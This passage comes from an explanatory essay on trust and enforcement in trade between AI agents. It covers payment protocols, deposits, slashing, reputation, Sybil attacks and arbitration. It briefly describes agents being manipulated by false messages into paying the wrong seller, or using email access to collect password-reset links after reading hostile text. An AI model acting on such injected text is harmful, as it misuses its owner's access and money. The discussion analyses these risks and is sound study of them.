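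Several companies have published protocols that let agents identify themselves and pay one another. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in trade between agents, describes the main protocols and how far each had progressed by early 2026.

- **x402**, which Coinbase started, builds payment into ordinary web requests. A machine answers a request with a price and payment instructions, and the agent pays and asks again. It had some early users.
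- **The Machine Payments Protocol**, from Stripe and Tempo, works in a similar way and adds a receipt. It can also open a session in which the agent sends small signed vouchers as it uses the service. Mao and colleagues considered it the most mature of the group.
- **The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)** lets agents agree on a payment before they commit to it. Bansal and colleagues report that Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, and that it uses signed authorisations called mandates. Mao and colleagues still classed it as a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation.
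- **ERC-8004** is a draft standard for agents on Ethereum that covers identity checks, spending limits and ways to withdraw an agent's authority.

A signature shows which key approved a payment, and a mandate can show that the owner allowed the agent to spend up to a set amount. A receipt makes it hard for the seller to deny that the buyer paid. The vouchers also make it practical to pay for storage by the hour.

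But after the buyer's agent has paid 7 euros and received a valid receipt, the month of storage still has not started. The buyer is in the same position as the buyer in the trust game after her first move, except that she can now prove she paid. The seller's signature may not help her much, because it identifies a key rather than the person who controls it.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent understood what it was signing. If a false message leads the buyer's agent to pay the wrong seller, the payment is still validly signed. The mandate limits how much the buyer can lose, but it can't show whether she wanted a particular purchase.

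Another survey, *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), traces this to the habit in computer security of checking a program's identity once, giving it a fixed set of permissions and then expecting it to behave predictably. An agent allowed to read its owner's email may use that access to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links, depending on what text it has just read.

They also prove that nobody can check every agent in advance. Suppose a perfect checker could decide, for any agent, whether it would ever attempt a forbidden action. For any computer program, one could build an agent that ignores all messages, runs that program and attempts the forbidden action only if the program stops. Checking this agent would reveal whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

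The proof is sound but shows less than Shi and colleagues suggest. It applies to ordinary software as much as to language models, and people rely on ordinary software every day. It rules out a checker that works for all agents, but it doesn't rule out a convincing test of one particular agent or a system that blocks a forbidden action when an agent attempts it. Language-model agents are harder to predict in practice because almost any text they read can change what they do, and testers can try only a tiny share of the possible texts.

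ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from March 2026, deals with delivery by giving each job a client, a provider and an evaluator. The client first puts money into the contract, the provider then submits the work, and the evaluator decides whether it meets the terms. Its designers cited more than $3 million of trade between agents without such protection, but nobody has audited that figure.

The evaluator has the same role as the trusted third party in the fair exchange problem. It can inspect a finished translation or a piece of code, but it has as much difficulty as the trustee did in checking a month of storage. If the evaluator is a language-model agent, it can misread the terms or believe a false message, as the buyer and seller can. Mao and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the evaluator also controls the outcome of the sale.

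## What rules, penalties and reputation can restore

The evaluator in ERC-8183 is part of what economists call an institution, a set of formal or informal rules and the means of securing compliance with them. An institution can change the trust game by removing the seller's option to cheat, making cheating less profitable, giving the buyer more information about the seller, or determining who pays for an accident.

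| Remedy | What it changes in the trust game | Who has to notice a violation | Who imposes the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regimentation | The moves open to the seller | Nobody, because none can occur | Nobody |
| Deposit | The gain from cheating | Whoever checks delivery | Whoever holds the money |
| Reputation | What the buyer knows about the seller | Earlier buyers | Later buyers |
| Arbitration with legal insurance | Who pays for an accident | The buyer | The arbitration board |

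### Blocking a violation or punishing it

Balke's taxonomy separates regimentation, which blocks violations, from enforcement, which rewards or penalises conduct. Her example of regimentation is an agent's "governor", platform software that receives every message the agent sends to other agents and blocks the forbidden ones. In a storage market, a governor could block an offer from a seller who has already sold all the space he registered.

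A governor controls only what passes through it. On eBay, another of Balke's examples, the platform can reject a bid that arrives after an auction has closed, but it does not control delivery. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues make the same point about a bank in *Regulated MAS*. The bank's software can make it impossible to overdraw an account, because the balance is an entry in the bank's own records, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more money than he has.

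A designer can make violations impossible when a rule concerns only records inside the system, as in an atomic swap. The designer has to enforce other rules by responding to violations after they happen, for example when somebody else's machine is supposed to store data for a month.

Balke asks who observes a violation and who imposes the sanction. A seller with a conscience observes and punishes his own violations, and the model's *m* measures the result. A buyer who stops buying after losing a file also does both. With reputation, one buyer observes the violation and others impose the sanction, so the remedy depends on what that buyer tells them.

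The sanction also has to fall on someone who cares about avoiding it. Noriega and colleagues treat a trading program as the representative of a person, who bears the consequences of the program's actions.

### A deposit that ignores intent

Suppose the seller gives a third party a deposit, *D*, before the buyer pays. He loses it if she does not get her file back, whatever the reason, and nobody else receives the money. The figures below are a calculation for the storage example, not a published result.

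| What happens | Seller's payoff without a deposit | Seller's payoff with a deposit of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| He delivers | 1 | 1 |
| He cheats | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| An outside failure stops the exchange | 0 | −0.6 |
| Average for an honest seller if *W* is 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

If nothing outside fails, a seller without a conscience compares 1 for delivering with *r* − *D* for cheating. He delivers when

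*D* > *r* − 1.

*W* does not appear in this condition because an accident costs him the deposit whatever he had planned to do. Nobody needs to estimate *G* or judge his intentions either. With *r* at 1.5, any deposit above 0.5 (2 euros) is enough. With a deposit of 2.40 euros, an honest seller loses an average of 24 cents a month to accidents he did not cause, which reduces his average profit from 3.60 euros to 3.36.

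The buyer no longer needs to know *p*. If every seller delivers when he can, she has only outside failures to worry about.

An arbitration board that convicted the seller after every failure would give him the same incentives as a deposit, as long as it could collect the penalty. But a seller who has already paid a deposit cannot escape the penalty by disappearing.

The condition assumes that the seller can deliver. A fraudster who owns no spare disk compares cheating with staying out of the market, and with a deposit of 2.40 euros he still makes 3.60 euros from every buyer who pays 6 euros. To keep him out, the deposit has to be at least as large as the price, which would reduce an honest seller's average profit to 3 euros. Each sale also needs its own deposit, since a seller with 100 customers and one deposit could delete all the customers' files and lose only that deposit.

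A deposit that sellers lose after any failure, intended or not, also encourages them to take care. The seller who would not spend 50 cents a month on a second disk has a reason to buy it if each failure costs him a deposit of more than 6.25 euros, because the disk then saves him more than it costs.

All of this depends on somebody knowing whether the seller delivered. If the seller decided, he would always claim that he had, and the deposit would be useless. If the buyer decided, she could deny an honest delivery to collect the deposit or, if nobody receives it, demand a euro from the seller for telling the truth.

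False denials also weaken the incentive for honesty. If buyers deny a share *f* of honest deliveries, an honest seller loses *fD* on average, and the deposit must exceed (*r* − 1)/(1 − *f*) to deter cheating. If buyers falsely deny one delivery in five, the minimum rises from 2 euros to 2.50, and the deposit of 2.40 is no longer enough. If they denied every delivery, no deposit would deter cheating, because the seller would lose it whether or not he delivered.

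### Ethereum's slashing rules

Ethereum punishes certain offences by taking away part of a validator's deposit, a penalty known as slashing. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) lists three grounds for it:

- The validator proposed two different blocks for the same slot.
- It voted for two different blocks as the latest one in the same slot.
- It cast two votes on checkpoints, which mark stages in the chain's history, and the span of one vote enclosed the span of the other.

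In each case, two signed messages contradict each other, so any machine can verify the offence, whatever the owner intended. But a machine that receives a block late cannot prove when the proposer sent it. The rules avoid this problem by covering only conduct that produces its own proof.

According to Ethereum's official guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a slashed validator gradually loses some of its stake while it waits for removal. On day 18 it pays a further "correlation penalty", which grows with the total stake of all validators slashed in the 36 days before its own slashing. A validator that offends alone loses only a small part of its stake, but if a great many offend at about the same time, each can lose everything.

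The rule thus uses the number of simultaneous offences instead of investigating intent, because an attack on the ledger needs many validators, while a mistake by one operator usually involves few. This is only a rough guide, since a bug in a widely used program could make thousands of honest validators commit the same offence in the same hour.

Most slashings seem to result from mistakes. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* attributes the majority to operators who unintentionally used one validator's signing key in two places. Consensys runs validators for customers, so it has an interest in making slashing look avoidable, but its explanation is plausible. An operator who fears an outage may keep a second machine ready with the same key, and if both machines run at once, they can sign contradictory votes.

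SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) describes one such case. On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators that used SSV, a system that divides one validator's duties among several operators. The validators belonged to the staking company Ankr, which had mistakenly started a parallel copy of them outside SSV during maintenance. SSV Labs had a motive to clear its own software, but Ankr confirmed the cause within about two and a half hours.

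Another SSV validator had lost part of its stake about an hour and a half earlier for signing two contradictory votes. SSV Labs found only one of the votes in its own records and was waiting for details from the owner, so the cause was still unknown, even though the two votes proved the offence.

By June 2026, Rated's *Slashings*, a public tracker, had counted 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents since the system began. Two companies, Kraken and Bitcoin Suisse, accounted for 207 of those validators. The tracker doesn't list causes, but known companies that look after other people's deposits seem more likely to have made mistakes than to have attacked the network. Only 92 of the slashings date from the most recent year, including Ankr's 39.

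The penalty for an isolated offence is now very small. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* estimates that a validator with 32 ether used to lose about 1 ether and, since the Electra upgrade, loses about 0.0078. At that rate, the initial penalties for Ankr's 39 validators would have totalled roughly 0.3 ether, if each held 32. The correlation penalty can hardly have added much, since more than 600,000 validators proposed blocks in early 2025. So small a penalty is reasonable if a lone offender has little to gain, but it would not deter a storage seller, who can profit from deleting a single file.

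### Deposits for storage

Filecoin is a network on which people sell storage, and its ledger regularly requires each provider to prove that it still holds the data. According to Filecoin's *Slashing*, a provider pays a fee for each day it fails to submit this proof for a sector, a fixed unit of its storage. The fees continue until the provider's wallet is empty, and the network then removes the provider.

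The network applies the same penalties whether the provider deleted the data or had a power cut, but the rules make some allowance for accidents. According to Filecoin's *Sector Faults*, there is no fee for the first day of a fault, so a provider that recovers quickly pays nothing. After more than 42 faulty days in a row, the provider pays a termination fee and the network drops the sector. The two pages give different figures for the daily fee, one slightly more than a day's expected rewards and the other 3.51 days' worth.

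Such a scheme is close to the deposit in the calculation, and it avoids false denials because the proof goes to the ledger rather than the buyer. But like the earlier daily proofs, it covers only storing the file, not returning it.

### How a reputation system works

Where nobody can verify delivery automatically, buyers can still tell one another what happened. König and Eymann (2011), in *Using Reputation Information on Internet-of-Services Markets*, describe a simple system called AVALANCHE. Each seller has a reputation, *R*, between 0 and 1. After a purchase, the buyer rates him 1 if he delivered and 0 if he did not, and a weight *α* determines how much the latest rating counts:

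new *R* = (1 − *α*) × old *R* + *α* × rating.

Buyers then compare sellers by an adjusted price, the asking price multiplied by 2 − *R*. Suppose one seller asks 6 euros and has a reputation *R* of 0.9, while another asks 5 euros and has a reputation of 0.6. Their adjusted prices are 6.60 and 7.00 euros, so the buyer chooses the first seller despite the higher asking price.

If *α* is 0.2 and the first seller fails to return a file, his reputation drops to 0.72 and his adjusted price rises to 7.68 euros. He now ranks behind his rival and needs three successful deliveries to get ahead again. Losing one sale in the meantime costs him 4 euros in profit, twice what he saved by deleting the file.

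Reputation therefore helps the buyer find trustworthy sellers and gives a seller without a conscience a reason to act like a trustworthy one. Like the deposit, it punishes an accident as severely as a fraud, since the buyer rates both 0. It works without a central authority, but only if a bad record stays with the seller who earned it, the ratings are true, and buyers can use them to choose sellers.

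### New names for old cheats

The eBay seller who abandoned his account after a week of frauds did not need to repair his reputation. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation can survive when anyone can freely abandon one identity and take another.

In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the partner gets −1. Everyone can look up the full history of every name. In each round, a fixed share of members leave and newcomers replace them.

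If names are permanent, members can make cheating unprofitable by cooperating with everyone except those who defected in the previous round. But if new names are free, a member can defect, collect the extra point and return in the next round as a newcomer with a clean record. The community could threaten to stop cooperating after any defection, but then one malicious member, or one person who hit the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

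In a more robust arrangement, newcomers cooperate with established members, who defect against them some of the time. An established member who cheats and changes his name is treated as a newcomer again, which cancels his gain. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, if a tenth of the members leave each round, established members exploit newcomers in about 58 percent of their meetings, and the average payoff per round is about 0.95 instead of 1. If a quarter leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.86.

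Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better. The loss therefore persists as long as names are free, and it first affects people who have done nothing wrong.

Internet communities had developed similar customs on their own. Friedman and Resnick cite a report that traders of cards for the game Magic required the person without a reputation to send first. A storage market could likewise make a new seller wait until the end of the month for payment. They also describe a woman who faked an illness and moved from one online support group to another, taking a new identity each time members found her out. After a similar fraud was discovered in a group for parents of premature babies, members arranged checks on who was really a parent, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

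Dues rely on a cheat using one name at a time. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can appear as many, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. A buyer who stores three copies with three apparent sellers may therefore have all of them on one participant's disk.

False identities can also earn a good record before misusing it. *SybilGuard* (Yu, 2008) gives the example of backup storage, where an attacker's identities store other people's files honestly for a while and then discard them, doing much more damage than the storage they provided was worth. On the figures used here, the attacker spends 2 euros a month on disk space to gain trust and can then destroy a file worth 15 euros to its owner.

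An entry fee makes each new name expensive, but the same fee is a heavier burden on poor members than on wealthy ones. Suppose that cheating once gains a member 1 extra point, that an honest member expects about 10 points in total, and that a wealthy member feels a loss of money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. To deter the wealthy, the fee has to outweigh the 1 point they would gain by cheating. The same fee would then be worth more than 100 points to the poor, who would not join. A deposit seems fairer because an honest member usually gets it back, but Friedman and Resnick object that some authority has to decide who forfeits it.

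They preferred a name that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs a new name without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope containing a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The applicant writes the new name in the letter. The intermediary confirms that this person has never applied before and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant can then show the signed letter to others, but the intermediary does not know which name it certified.

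A member who cheats under such a name cannot get another. Anyone may still trade under an ordinary name, but others have good reason to refuse to trade with them. The method preserves privacy, but it needs a central authority to verify that each applicant is a different person, as Douceur's result requires.

### False and missing reports

A record is also misleading if buyers don't report some failures. Suppose a seller fails in 20 of 100 sales, and every satisfied buyer leaves a rating but only half of the disappointed buyers do. The seller's record then shows 10 failures in 90 ratings, or 11 percent.

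Friedman and Resnick note that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, urged users in 1998 to give negative feedback when it was deserved, apparently because users were withholding it for fear of retaliation. They also mention a buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than he had paid, with a request not to leave a negative comment. These anecdotes do not show how common the problem was. *Trusting Privacy in the Cloud* (Prüfer, 2014) cites two other studies for the view that omitted and biased feedback can make feedback systems unreliable.

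When people can easily create new names, they can easily invent reports. In AVALANCHE with *α* at 0.2, a new seller who starts at 0.5 reaches 0.84 after five successful sales to himself. He could also buy from a rival under another name and falsely report that the file never came. Requiring proof of payment for each rating would stop people from reviewing sellers they never paid, but a seller who buys from himself has a genuine receipt and loses only the platform's commission.

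Prüfer proposes replacing some of this feedback with investigation. Auditors would inspect cloud storage and computing providers and certify those that handle data responsibly. But an auditor whom the provider pays may prefer to be lenient. Prüfer cites evidence that when nobody scrutinised the certifiers properly, websites with "trust" labels were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without them.

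In his design, a nonprofit association governed by both providers and users therefore supervises the auditors. A harmed user can complain to the association, which investigates. If the complaint is justified, the association compensates the user, withdraws the provider's certificate and bans the auditor. The compensation gives users a reason to report harm, which ordinary feedback does not. Prüfer supports the design with a model rather than a trial. Because every audit costs money, the design would suit a company with a data centre better than an individual with a spare disk.

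### Markets that assign partners

Even accurate reputations don't help a buyer who cannot choose her seller. Many proposals for trading computing power rely on a double auction, in which buyers and sellers send bids to a central auctioneer. The auctioneer pairs them and sets the price, and the buyer learns who her seller is only after the deal is done.

König and Eymann simulated such a market with 200 buyers and 200 sellers. When buyers paid first, a tenth of the sellers were cheats, and when buyers paid afterwards, a tenth of the buyers were. All traders used the AVALANCHE system, and newcomers gradually replaced them. Under the ordinary auction, traders consistently kept about 90 percent of their agreements, the rate expected if nobody had any information.

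The two researchers then added one step. After pairing two traders, the auctioneer tells each the other's name, but not the price, and asks whether the partner is acceptable. The deal goes ahead only if both agree. Hiding the price prevents traders from refusing a partner in order to hold out for better terms.

With this change, traders kept significantly more of their agreements, and cheats completed fewer deals than honest traders. The share of agreements kept did not reach 100 percent because records took time to build up and unknown traders kept arriving. König and Eymann also measured how far each trader's money was out of line with the services it had delivered or received. When buyers paid first, the average deviation fell from 149.1 to 20.0. The results held when up to about 40 percent of traders were cheats.

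Each trader in this simulation is either honest or a cheat, so the result shows that reputation can separate the two but doesn't test whether fear of a bad record makes cheats behave. But the reason for the improvement is simple enough to apply to real markets. A reputation has no effect until somebody can refuse to trade because of it. The negotiating agents that rated the saboteur correctly but still didn't reach more agreements had a related problem, although the rules left them free to act on their ratings.

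### Arbitration with legal insurance

Deposits and ratings both penalize honest sellers for some accidents. An insurer could bear the loss instead, but Friedman and Resnick point out that insurance creates moral hazard. A buyer whose insurer refunds every lost file can buy from the cheapest seller without checking that seller's record.

The legal insurance in Balke and Eymann's model covers the fee that a buyer owes if the arbitration board dismisses her complaint. She pays for the insurance whether or not she needs it. The insurance also lowers the value that *G* must exceed for the board to convict, from one half to *L*.

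With *L* at 25 percent and *W* at 0.1, the outcome depends on how many sellers comply:

- Above 96 percent, the board dismisses every complaint, even from insured buyers. Insurance is a waste of money, cheating pays, and the share falls.
- Between 89 and 96 percent, insured buyers win their cases, while uninsured buyers would lose and so do not complain.
- Below 89 percent, the board convicts for insured and uninsured buyers alike, so insurance adds only its cost.

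In the middle range, the share of sellers who comply depends on whether the insurance is worth its price. Near the top of the range, about 13 percent of purchases fail. If the board awards 9 euros for each failure, insurance brings the buyer 1.20 euros a month on average. If it costs less than that, insured buyers do better than others and become more common, cheats face more convictions, and the share of sellers who comply settles at 96 percent. If it costs more than 1.80 euros, it isn't worth buying anywhere in the range, and the share falls back to 89 percent.

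The general formula for the upper resting point is

*p* = (1 − *W* − *L*) / [(1 − *W*)(1 − *L*)].

As *L* falls towards zero, *p* rises towards 1, and the board comes closer to punishing every failure, as a deposit does automatically.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Everyone knows *p* and *W*, failures are always total, and *W* is below one half. Buyers insure out of habit rather than by decision, and the habit spreads when it benefits them. Compensation is also assumed to have the same value on the buyer's and seller's scales, although in the storage example a payment of 9 euros is 0.6 on the buyer's scale and 2.25 on the seller's.

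The effect of the legal advice is hard to explain, because the board knows only the averages, which are the same for every buyer, and it is unclear what a better lawyer could tell it. There is also reason for caution about favouring buyers. Prüfer cites a 2013 study of a Chinese trading platform by Cai and colleagues, which found that more buyer protection can reduce the number of honest sellers.

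Balke and Eymann called their assumptions slightly restrictive and planned to relax them in simulations that would also include reputation. Two omissions seem more serious for an open system. Buyers in the model never complain about a file they have received, and the board can always make a convicted seller pay. A seller who has already left under another name will pay only if somebody holds his deposit.
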